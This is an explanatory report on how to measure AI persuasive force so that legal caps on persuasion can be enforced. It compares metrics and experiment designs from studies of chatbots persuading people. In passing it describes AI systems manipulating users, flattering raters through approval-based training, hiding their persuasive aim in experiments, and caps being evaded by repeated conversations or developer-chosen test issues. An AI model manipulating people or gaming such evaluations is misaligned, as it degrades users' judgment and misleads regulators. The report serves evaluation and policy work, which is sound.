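# Measuring Persuasive Force So That Limits on Persuasion Can Be Enforced

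## What a limit on persuasion is meant to protect, and what it needs in order to work

A cap on persuasion forbids a persuader from changing people's beliefs or behaviour by more than a stated amount. The idea comes from writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future, who think machines may become better at changing minds than any human advocate. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, want to limit people's exposure to "extreme AI persuasion capabilities" and restrict their deployment until finer defences exist. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, calls for laws on how far anyone may use language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) to persuade, though he is unsure what those laws should look like.

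Neither proposal includes a numerical limit or defines the quantity to be limited. Enforcing either one would require a way to measure persuasive force, meaning how much a given source moves a given audience under stated conditions, compared with no contact or a neutral alternative.

### Why AI persuasion might need a limit

Finnveden expects AI to become much better than people at persuasion, mainly because an AI system could hold more conversations than any human ever has, and its developer could train it on the record of all of them. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote an early and detailed account of the risk in 2021, argued that persuasion is well suited to training because it is a short task with plentiful feedback. A developer can easily ask a rater whether an answer was convincing, but finding out whether it was correct takes someone who knows the subject. Training on customer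 approval can therefore produce a system that tells people what they want to hear, even if nobody intended to build a persuasive one.

A limit on persuasion is also meant to keep what people believe tied to what is true. A true claim has some advantage over a false one, because evidence for it keeps turning up and people can check it. A strong enough persuader could overcome that advantage and convince people of either one. Public opinion would then depend less on what is true and more on what the people who control the AI systems want the public to believe.

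A society in this position might not recover, because people need good judgment to notice that their judgment has gone wrong. Finnveden adds that people may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and so lose the means of ever changing their minds. He thinks the danger is greatest in ethics and other parts of philosophy, where there are few objective standards. Someone who has reasoned their way to a bad moral view may see no obvious failure, such as a collapsed bridge, that would expose the mistake, and so may go on holding the view and trusting the reasoning behind it.

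Barnes found the evidence on existing persuasion techniques mixed, with no clear example of an easy method that works at scale. She also had an evolutionary reason for doubt, because creatures that strangers could easily talk into acting against their own interests would not have done well. But she thought long exposure to an AI might change this. Friends and partners probably shape a person's views far more than advertisements do, and an AI companion or tutor could spend as many hours with someone as a friend does. She put the threat from AI persuasion at perhaps a tenth the size of the standard one, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own against human wishes, though she said her numbers were rough.

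Barnes also tried to describe strong persuasion in terms an observer could check. People from an industrialised society are warned that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie and can fabricate images and video, and they then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI counts as highly competent at persuasion if about half of them come away trusting it over their other sources of information and still do so for the next few days. This is close to a test, because it specifies an audience, a set of conditions, an outcome and a rate. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people would have come away just as trusting after talking to a well-informed human.

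### The long reflection, and keeping it apart from competition

Many of these writers have in mind the loss of a "Long Reflection", a period in which people would work out what is worth valuing before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. It is the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity that the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted in *What is existential security*. Humanity would first reach a state where the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then hold the reflection, then achieve its potential. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since explained that he did not intend an exact plan.

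Estimates of how long the deliberation would take have fallen sharply. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, as Stefan Torges recalls in *ForeWord* (November 2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. By 2026 some thinkers took seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough, with AI doing most of the intellectual work. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a middle course, in which a one-month global convention could adopt a one-year temporary constitution, then renegotiate, and continue for as long as the deliberation needs.

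Torges doubts that AI can compress the whole process. He argues that AI can speed up learning facts, but that changing values is different, because people do not come to care about something just by being told that a wiser version of themselves would. He thinks AI can act only as a kind of mentor or friend in changing values, and that people will have to judge whether its influence serves or undermines them. They must base that judgment, in his view, on the means the AI used and the quality of the relationship, rather than on where they end up. If he is right, a cap based only on how far people move will miss part of what matters on moral questions.

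A long reflection consists of people talking to one another and changing their minds, so its conclusions are only as good as what persuades them. If the most persuasive party wins, humanity could settle on conclusions that nobody would have reached by good reasoning, and then act on them irreversibly. A shorter reflection would also leave less time for people to abandon a mistaken consensus.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has proposed a way to protect the process. He distinguishes competition, in which people and groups struggle for money, power and security, from deliberation, in which they work out what they want. Competition tends to reward whichever views spread best, so he suggests separating the two. Each person would delegate the competing to AI systems that earn money and provide protection on their behalf,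 while deliberating at a human pace. Once people knew what they wanted, they would direct their AI systems to use the accumulated influence to pursue it. Christiano suggests this instead of pausing competition, because a pause would have to halt economic development as well as war, since growth also gives one side an advantage.

Christiano expects persuasion to weaken the separation between deliberation and competition. Talking to other people is a critical part of deliberating well, but it also gives rivals a chance to manipulate. He offers no clean solution, though he suggests that people might agree among themselves to avoid some kinds of manipulation. He is also uneasy about removing competition at all, because it currently checks bad thinking.

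How much this matters depends on how often people recover from bad ideas. Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years, guessed in an exchange with Christiano that the future would lose more than half of its potential value to failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10 percent to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to harder ones. Neither had much data to support his guess. Dai also said that almost nobody was working on how to define manipulation or enforce an agreement against it.

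### Rational persuasion and manipulation

An agreement of that kind needs definitions, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable ones. It uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence. In this report, persuasion likewise means changing what a person believes or does through communication, by any means short of force.

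Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as when a fitness coach explains the proven health benefits of exercise. If the same coach shames the client about their body, that is manipulation. Under the definition in El-Sayed and colleagues, a manipulative message exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, and does so in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is only one kind of manipulation, since shaming someone need not involve any falsehood.

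El-Sayed and colleagues, following the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, distinguish two ways manipulation can get around a person's reasoning. It can bypass reason by operating outside the person's awareness, or counter reason by setting off a desire or emotion that the person notices and that conflicts with their considered judgment. The second kind is hard to detect by asking people whether they felt manipulated, since they may have noticed the emotion and regarded it as their own.

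The coach uses both methods, perhaps in a single sentence, and the paper concedes that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. The distinction also doesn't separate harmless persuasion from harmful persuasion. Rational persuasion can make a child ill if someone gives a parent excellent reasons to serve a nutritious meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. People disagree about whether a cap should still exempt correct arguments.

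The main limitation of these definitions for measurement is that they classify messages by kind but don't measure how persuasive they are. A weak manipulative advertisement and an overwhelming one both count as manipulation. A regulator could ban the whole category, but could not use the definitions alone to decide how much persuasion is too much.

### Four requirements for an enforceable cap

Drink-driving law has all the parts that a limit on persuasion would need. It limits a defined quantity, the concentration of alcohol in the blood. A breath test estimates that quantity, and two officers who test the same driver should get about the same reading, so drivers have less reason to contest it. The law also sets a threshold, 0.08 percent in most American states, so that officers don't have to argue over who seemed drunk. A driver who exceeds the threshold faces a fine or loses their licence.

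Persuasion is a harder case because persuasive force depends on more than the persuader. The same chatbot might greatly change students' views on a zoning question they had never considered, but not change committed partisans' views on abortion. So a cap has to specify the audience, the topic and the conditions along with the number.

The four requirements are at very different stages. Researchers have several candidate quantities but don't agree on which one a cap should limit. They can measure persuasion repeatably with opinion-shift experiments, which are randomised studies that compare the beliefs of people exposed to a persuader with those of people who were not. Some AI developers have written thresholds for persuasion or manipulation into their safety policies, but no law seems to set a numerical one.

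The law does attach consequences to some persuasion, but its criteria are vaguer than a measured force. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a European proposal, since enacted in the EU's AI Act, to ban AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. The system must do this by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause or be likely to cause "significant harm". A cap would use numbers instead of these phrases. The ban also does not cover systems that greatly influence people through legitimate argument.

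Some rules can be enforced without measuring persuasive force. Finnveden suggests that the law could require AI content paid for by a political campaign to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same position with every user. An inspector could check either rule by reading transcripts. But these rules only constrain how a system persuades, so a consistent, well-cited system might still be extremely persuasive. Testing whether the rules work would still require measurement, and Finnveden proposes experiments to find out whether such constraints make it harder to instil false beliefs.

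### The statistics of an opinion-shift experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know how far a chatbot can move people towards the view that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. She recruits 1,000 people and randomly assigns 500 of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other 500, the control group, talk to the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100.

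Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If people chose their own conversation, those who picked the one about road charges might already have favoured the charge, and the researcher could not separate their prior views from the chatbot's influence. With random assignment, the two groups should differ only by chance before the conversations begin. Comparison with the control group also accounts for anything else that shifts opinion during the study, such as a news story about traffic.

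Suppose the average rating is 58 in the group that heard the argument and 50 in the control group. The difference, 8 points, is the average treatment effect. We can't tell from it how much any one person moved, because the average would be the same whether everyone moved by 8 points or one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

Whether 8 points is a lot depends partly on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation measures that spread as roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. If it is 25 points here, the chatbot moved people by 8/25, or 0.32 standard deviations. Researchers often report effects this way to compare studies that used different scales. However, the same 8-point shift would be twice as large in standard deviations if the audience's opinions were half as spread out.

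The last term is the confidence interval. Another 1,000 people would have given a slightly different answer, and the interval shows how uncertain the estimate is for that reason. With a standard deviation of 25 in both groups, the 95 percent interval is

8 ± 1.96 × √(25²/500 + 25²/500) ≈ 8 ± 3.1,

or from about 4.9 to 11.1 points. The 95 percent refers to the method: if the researcher repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 people in each group the interval would run from about −2 to 18, and the study could not even rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

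Suppose the law caps the effect at 10 points. The estimate of 8 is below the cap, but the interval from the larger study extends past 10, so the true effect may exceed the limit. Narrowing the interval to one point either side of the estimate would take about 4,800 people in each group, for one topic and one version of the chatbot. A regulator who cannot pay for that has to decide in advance whether the whole interval must lie below the cap, which makes the developer bear the uncertainty, or only the estimate, which makes the public bear it.

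## Choosing the quantity to limit

The road-charge example measured persuasion in points on a 100-point scale, and a law could do the same. Researchers also use several other measures, and a persuader can exceed a limit on one while staying well within a limit on another. Whoever drafts a limit therefore has to choose the measure before debating the number.

### Points and standard deviations

The simplest measure is the average treatment effect, written here with m_T for the treated group's mean rating and m_C for the control group's:

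shift in points = m_T − m_C

For a yes-or-no question, the same subtraction works on the percentages of people who answer yes. A judge or voter can understand the result without training in statistics.

An average can hide how many people changed sides. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and humans argue for British policies in text chats. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the AI systems moved people about 13 points and elite competitive debaters about 8. Among people who started out opposed, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. These raw shares include people who would have changed their answer anyway, but few readers would guess them from a 5-point gap in the averages.

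The shift also depends on how much room people have to move. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 can rise only 5 points, however good the argument. In the same experiments, the AI systems' lead over humans was 8.7 points among people whose initial support for the policy was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial support was fairly high. Hackenburg and colleagues think lack of room may explain part of the difference.

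Dividing the shift by the standard deviation, s, gives a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (m_T − m_C) / s

Small samples tend to exaggerate d, so researchers who combine studies often multiply it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants, and call the result Hedges' g. A legal limit on either d or g would have the odd effect of letting persuaders shift a polarised public further than one that largely agrees. For example, a cap of 0.3 standard deviations would allow a 9-point shift in an audience whose ratings have a standard deviation of 30, but only a 3-point shift where the standard deviation is 10.

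### The persuasion rate

Economists who study advertising and the news media often want to know what share of the people who were not already convinced a message won over. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate for this purpose in 2007, in a study of how Fox News affected voting. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the field, write it as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y_0)

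Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups who do what the persuader wanted, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y_0 is the share who would have done it with no message. Researchers often cannot observe y_0, so they use y_C instead.

Suppose that letters urging people to vote raise turnout by 1 percentage point, which looks like a small effect. If only 10 percent of the treated group received a letter, and 80 percent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

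The correction for exposure is accurate only if the estimate of exposure is. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, the persuasion rate on donations is 0.94 percent if the rhetoric could have reached every Twitter user in the average county, and about 9.45 percent if it could have reached a tenth of them. A chatbot experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter knows who had the conversation, but a regulator judging a real campaign usually would not know who was exposed to it.

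Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, asked when the formula gives the probability that a person who would not have acted without the message acts with it. It does so if everyone assigned to the message receives it, nobody in the control group does, and the message deters nobody from acting. Otherwise the result can be badly wrong. If the letters had raised turnout by 3 points instead of 1, the formula would give 150 percent, which is impossible for a share. This can happen when the people who received letters were less likely to vote than the average person, so more of them were left to persuade than the formula assumes. In the published version, Jun and Lee conclude that the usual measure often overstates the true rate.

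Backlash makes the formula understate persuasion. Suppose a message wins over 25 people in every 100 but loses 15 supporters, so support rises from 50 to 60 percent. The formula divides the net gain of 10 by the 50 people who were against and gives 20 percent, but the message converted half of those 50. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) shows that the formula gives only a lower bound on the share converted in such cases.

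The backward persuasion rate is the share of people who agree after hearing the message who would not have agreed without it. With full exposure and no backlash, it is (y_T − y_C)/y_T. This rate suits someone who worries that a persuader has manufactured a body of opinion, because it estimates how much of that opinion the persuader created.

A law that used the phrase "persuasion rate" would have to define it, because other researchers use it differently. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses it for a raw share, which it compares with the 20 percent expected by chance. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the "successful persuasion rate" is the share of dialogues after which a person moved at all in the intended direction on a 10-point scale. A model that scores above 60 percent crosses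 a "yellow line" that calls for stronger safeguards.

The Shanghai test had no control group. People who answer the same question twice with little thought tend to drift back towards the middle of the scale, and because the AI mostly argued against each person's initial view, the test would count that drift as persuasion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.1 percent, which is above the threshold, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people would have shifted after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

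### Odds and log-odds

The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 80 percent support means odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio compares the two groups:

odds ratio = [y_T/(1 − y_T)] / [y_C/(1 − y_C)]

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used odds ratios to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted how many people crossed the midpoint to the model's side. They separately counted people who already leaned the model's way, or started at exactly 50, and became more convinced. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so an odds ratio of 1 means that the model was as persuasive as the cards, and both may have changed people's views a lot.

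Counting crossings of the midpoint picks up changes of side that an average can't show, but it ignores the size of each move, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but one from 5 to 49 does not. An odds ratio also does not show the starting and ending percentages. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1 to 2 percent or from 50 to 67 percent.

The change in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio:

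change in log-odds = ln[y_T/(1 − y_T)] − ln[y_C/(1 − y_C)]

The appeal of measuring persuasion in log-odds comes from probability theory. If a person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence shifts their log-odds by the same amount wherever they start, but shifts their probability more in the middle of the range than near the ends. A cap on the shift in log-odds would in effect limit how strongly the persuader's words could act as evidence for the listener. However, this reasoning is about one person's degree of belief and applies only loosely to the share of a crowd that answers yes. The measure is also very sensitive at the extremes. A fringe view that goes from 1 to 2 percent support gains 0.70 in log-odds, more than a view that goes from 50 to 60 percent.

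### Three ten-point shifts

Suppose an AI system argues for three policies, and everyone in the treated group hears it. The AI raises support from 10 to 20 percent for the first policy, from 50 to 60 percent for the second, and from 80 to 90 percent for the third. The table adds a fourth policy, for which support rises from 40 to 53 percent. The table's last column is based on three alternative caps: 12 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 25 percent, and a log-odds increase of 0.6.

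| Support without and with the AI | Points | Standard deviations | Persuasion rate | Change in log-odds | Caps exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 10 | 0.28 | 11% | 0.81 | Log-odds |
| 50% → 60% | 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.41 | None |
| 80% → 90% | 10 | 0.28 | 50% | 0.81 | Persuasion rate and log-odds |
| 40% → 53% | 13 | 0.26 | 22% | 0.53 | Points |

The 12-point cap allows all three 10-point shifts, from 10 to 20 percent, from 50 to 60 percent and from 80 to 90 percent. The persuasion-rate cap bars only the rise from 80 to 90 percent, because the AI converted half of the remaining holdouts. The log-odds cap bars both that rise and the one from 10 to 20 percent. It allows the rise from 50 to 60 percent, although only that one would turn a tied referendum into a clear win. Only the 12-point cap would bar the rise from 40 to 53 percent, which turns a minority into a majority.

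The backward persuasion rate would reverse the order again. The AI accounts for half of the support for the first policy, 17 percent for the second and 11 percent for the third. So the third case is the most persuasive by one version of the persuasion rate, and the first is the most persuasive by the other. Statistics cannot settle which version a law should adopt, because that depends on whether the law is mainly meant to protect the last dissenters from a majority or to stop someone from creating a movement out of nothing.

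### Actions and lasting effects

A cap could also apply to a persuader's effect on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after chatting with an AI. The chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

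The versions of the AI that most changed people's opinions of a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Telling the AI to fill its messages with information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

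Correlations based on 15 and 8 data points are very imprecise, and a true correlation of about 0.5 would be compatible with either. But the finding about who moved is a problem for any cap on opinion change alone, because a system could comply with the cap and still be very good at getting sympathisers to act.

When the effect is measured also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months after the policy chats. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. For the AI systems, a cap on the effect after several months would be about a seventh as strict as the same cap applied on the day of the chat. The right time to measure depends on the decision at stake. An effect that lasts a week is enough to win an election held that week, but it would matter little to a long reflection that takes years,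 unless the persuader repeats the attempt.

### How many conversations, and with whom

Most of these figures describe the effect of a single conversation. A persuader could easily evade a cap per message by sending more messages, or a cap per conversation by holding more conversations. Suppose each conversation converts 5 percent of the people who are still unconvinced, and nobody changes back. After ten conversations, the persuader has converted 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If effects fade as quickly as the follow-up suggests, the total would be much lower. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound these effects, so nobody can yet convert a limit per conversation into a cumulative one.

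In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object to short-term attitude change as the standard measure because, they argue, it treats persuasion as a response to a single stimulus, when persuasion unfolds over time and depends on what people believe about the machine. Some people in the transcripts they studied dismissed a chatbot as naive about official sources. Someone who came to trust it over several months might react differently to the same words. A cumulative cap would fit this account best, but enforcing it would require tracking all of a person's contact with a persuader.

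A cap must also specify whose movement counts. The political scientist Alexander Coppock's main empirical claim in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) is that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction and by about the same amount. If he is right, a cap on the average protects nearly everyone. The debating experiments fit this only roughly, since the AI systems' lead over humans ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across 49 overlapping subgroups.

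Nobody can measure a conversation's effect on the most susceptible individual, because that would require seeing the same person with and without the conversation. A regulator can measure the effect on groups, such as teenagers or people with dementia, but has to name them in advance. If the regulator tests 49 groups and applies the cap to whichever group moved most, chance will make the worst result look worse than it is.

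### An absolute level or a human baseline

Some people would object less to a persuasive AI if it were no more persuasive than a good human advocate. A cap could therefore limit the ratio of the AI's effect to a human baseline, which is the effect that human persuaders achieve in the same test. An easy topic or a gullible audience raises both numbers, so the ratio depends less on the choice of topic and audience than the AI's effect alone does.

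A cap relative to human persuasiveness is difficult to set because it depends on which humans are tested. In the debating experiments, the human effect was 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for winners of a persuasion tournament, 8.3 for elite debaters and 9.7 for debaters who had trained against the AI. The AI systems were about 2.7 times as persuasive as the first group and 1.4 times as persuasive as the last, so a cap of twice the human baseline would bar them if the first group set the baseline but allow them if the last group did.

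The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. In comparisons with canvassers from the same firm, it was about 1.9 for opinions on policy and 3.2 for donations to Save the Children. At the follow-up on opinions, the ratio rose to nearly 5, although the gap had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. By then the human effect was so close to zero that the ratio meant very little.

### Combining studies that measured different things

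The lack of a common measure also makes it hard to say how AI compares with people overall. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. They found no clear difference, with an average Hedges' g of 0.02 in favour of AI and a 95 percent interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

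That average covers very different results. I², which estimates the share of variation among results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance, was 76 percent. The studies measured six different outcomes: attitude change, support for a policy, agreement with a claim, intention to act, compliance with advice, and how effective people thought a message was. The last is an opinion about the message, and a person can admire an argument without being persuaded by it. Hedges' g expresses all six in standard deviations, but they still measure different things.

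Hölbling and colleagues could account for 82 percent of the variation between studies using the AI model, topic area and conversation format together. They warn that this may be an artefact, because they fitted six coefficients to 12 results. Their search ended in May 2025, so the newest system it covers is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is well behind those in the debating experiments.

In *AutoSynthesis* (July 2026), Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues had a team of AI agents redo the analysis from scratch. The agents found a g of 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226, and an I² of 88 percent. They included five of the original seven studies and added three, one of which measured people's preferences between messages and did not belong. Their question was also broader, because it allowed comparison messages that no human had written.

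Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. But a rule that AI may not be more persuasive than people would be clearly violated according to the second analysis and not violated according to the first. Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each analysis included.

### What speaks for each measure

Points are the strongest candidate for the default. They are easy to explain, most existing experiments report them or something close, and their margin of error is simple to calculate. Standard deviations help the people who set a cap compare past studies, but the law itself should not use them.

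The persuasion rate suits a law meant to protect dissenters, because a fixed limit on it allows a smaller percentage-point rise as fewer dissenters remain. The estimate also becomes less precise as their number falls. With 500 people in each group, a rise from 80 to 90 percent has an interval of about 6 to 14 points, while the interval for its persuasion rate is roughly 31 to 64 percent. Log-odds are attractive if the law should not favour whichever side is ahead, because they treat a growing minority and a growing majority alike. Whether opinion crosses the midpoint is the natural measure for anything that people will decide by a vote.

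Limits on changes in behaviour come closest to the harms most people have in mind, and a signature or a donation is harder to dismiss than a number on a slider. But each kind of action needs its own test, and researchers can ethically test only low-stakes actions. Persistence matters most for irreversible decisions, but a developer would have to wait months for the result and might have replaced the system by then. None of these measures shows whether the persuader was right, because testing that requires questions with known answers.

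A regulator can make the choice of measure matter less by testing on questions that divide people about evenly. If support starts anywhere between 40 and 55 percent, a 10-point rise corresponds to a persuasion rate of 17 to 22 percent and a log-odds change of 0.40 to 0.42, so caps on the three measures would nearly always agree. But such a test would not show whether the system could talk people out of something almost all of them believe.

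## Running an opinion-shift experiment

A mistake at any step of an opinion-shift experiment can raise or lower the score. Two large British projects show how researchers handle the steps. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions with 76,977 participants. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) then ran debating experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Both projects recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

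### Choosing the issues

An AI system may persuade well on one issue and badly on another, so a score based on a few issues can mislead. The 2025 experiments began with ten positions from opinion polls. The researchers balanced left-wing and right-wing positions and picked ones with moderate public support, so that participants had room to change their views. For later rounds, they collected 611 topics from the polling company YouGov's website. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o discard unsuitable topics and write extra positions in 15 policy areas, then removed unclear ones by hand, which left 697.

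Testing an AI on few issues limits precision, and recruiting more people can't fix this. If an AI's true effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points and a regulator tests it on ten issues drawn at random, the choice of issues alone gives the average a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3/√10, or about 0.95 points. The standard error would be about 2.1 points with two issues and about 0.1 with 697. The first study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on only two issues, immigration and the minimum wage, so a ranking based on it might not hold on other issues.

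In the debating experiments, the debaters voted for the ten positions they expected to argue best. That helped the humans, which makes the AI's win more convincing, but it also means the ten issues are not typical. The AI's lead across them ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. A developer that could pick the issues for its own test might choose ones on which its system does badly, so a regulator should draw them at random from a long list.

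### Measuring belief beforehand

In both projects, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 100 before the conversation. For example, when the position was that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even at a higher cost of living, they rated how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating and averaged the three. The reversed question reduces the effect of careless answers, since someone who drags every slider to the far right scores 67 instead of 100.

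People's starting views differ far more than a conversation is likely to change them. Measuring each person's view before the conversation lets the researcher remove most of that variation from the comparison. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) recommended this practice to political scientists in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, and their results suggest that it cuts the number of participants needed by 40 to 80 percent.

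Participants who rate their opinion before the persuasion attempt may stick to that number afterwards to look consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by running six well-known experiments with and without repeated measurement on 13,163 Americans. Repeated measurement made the effects look slightly smaller. The researchers still recommend it in most cases, because the gain in precision usually matters more than the small bias. For a cap on persuasion, though, the bias always favours the developer. A regulator could estimate its size by asking a random subset of participants for their opinion only afterwards.

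The extra questions also make the survey longer. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the promised gain in precision depends on not losing any participants because of the design.

### Assigning people and choosing the control

Researchers assign people to groups after the first measurement so that they know the starting views even of those who later drop out. In the first of the 2025 experiments, 75 percent of participants had a conversation with an AI that tried to persuade them, 5 percent read a 200-word persuasive message, and 20 percent were in the control group. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about a harmless subject such as dogs, office work or e-books.

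A chat with an AI about an unrelated subject makes a better control than a blank page because both groups then spend time talking to an AI and differ only in the subject they discuss. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, the control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page, so the measured effect could include any change that comes from chatting with an AI on any subject.

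A control that itself persuades lowers the score. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o moved people 8.8 points in conversation and 6.1 points with a written message, both compared with the non-political control. If the researchers had used the written message as the control, the chatbot would have scored about 3 points. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro has this problem, because its comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

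Even a neutral control topic can overlap with the issue being tested. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group talk about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. A conversation about recycling, for example, would be a poor control for a petition about plastic waste.

### Holding the conversation and measuring again

Conversations in both projects lasted two to ten turns. In the 2025 experiments they averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. The researchers told the AI which position to argue for and instructed it to hide its aim. Afterwards, they asked participants which side the AI had argued for, because a model that refuses the task or argues the wrong way would look unpersuasive for reasons unrelated to its ability.

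In the debating experiments, the researchers also disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could pass off AI text as their own, and they didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine.

Participants then answered the same three questions again. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly, an error known as a demand effect. Comparing them with the control group doesn't remove this error, because people who have just talked about dogs can't tell which way the researchers want their opinions to shift. Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are less affected, because both groups have heard arguments for the same side.

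In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for these effects by telling some participants what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results across five replicated experiments with more than 12,000 people. Even offering money for the expected answer had no detectable effect on average. Sood suggested an explanation, discussed in *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), that many participants don't take in what they read. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the effects are limited and that good design normally deals with them.

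This evidence comes largely from surveys and economic games, and may not carry over to a ten-minute conversation with a courteous partner who keeps making the same case. A participant might move the slider a little out of politeness. A regulator who worries about this could deliberately press people towards a particular answer, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) did in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. The resulting shift is a plausible upper limit on how far people would move to please a researcher who applied no such pressure.

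Hackenburg and colleagues defend the debating experiments differently, arguing that people who were just being polite, or not paying attention, would not still hold the new view months later. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points of the AI's effect that lasted were real persuasion, but it doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 points was real persuasion that faded.

### Who leaves and who returns

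Drop-out distorts the comparison if one group loses more people than another. In the first 2025 experiment, 3.1 percent of the control group left before the second measurement, compared with 10.6 percent of people who talked to the weakest model. If the people who left were the ones annoyed by the model's arguments, those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original view, and the main results held.

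Drop-out also differed between groups in two of the four debating experiments, so the researchers used a harsher check there, called Lee bounds. If 5 percent of one group leaves and only 3 percent of the other, the analyst evens them up by removing about 2 percent of the fuller group. The analyst first removes the people with the highest final ratings, then repeats the calculation removing those with the lowest instead, which gives a range for the true effect. The AI's lead over humans stayed above zero throughout that range.

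Everyone in these studies also chose to join a paid research panel, and people who would never join one may react differently. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their participants to match the British census on age, sex and education, and the results barely changed, but weighting by these traits can't correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

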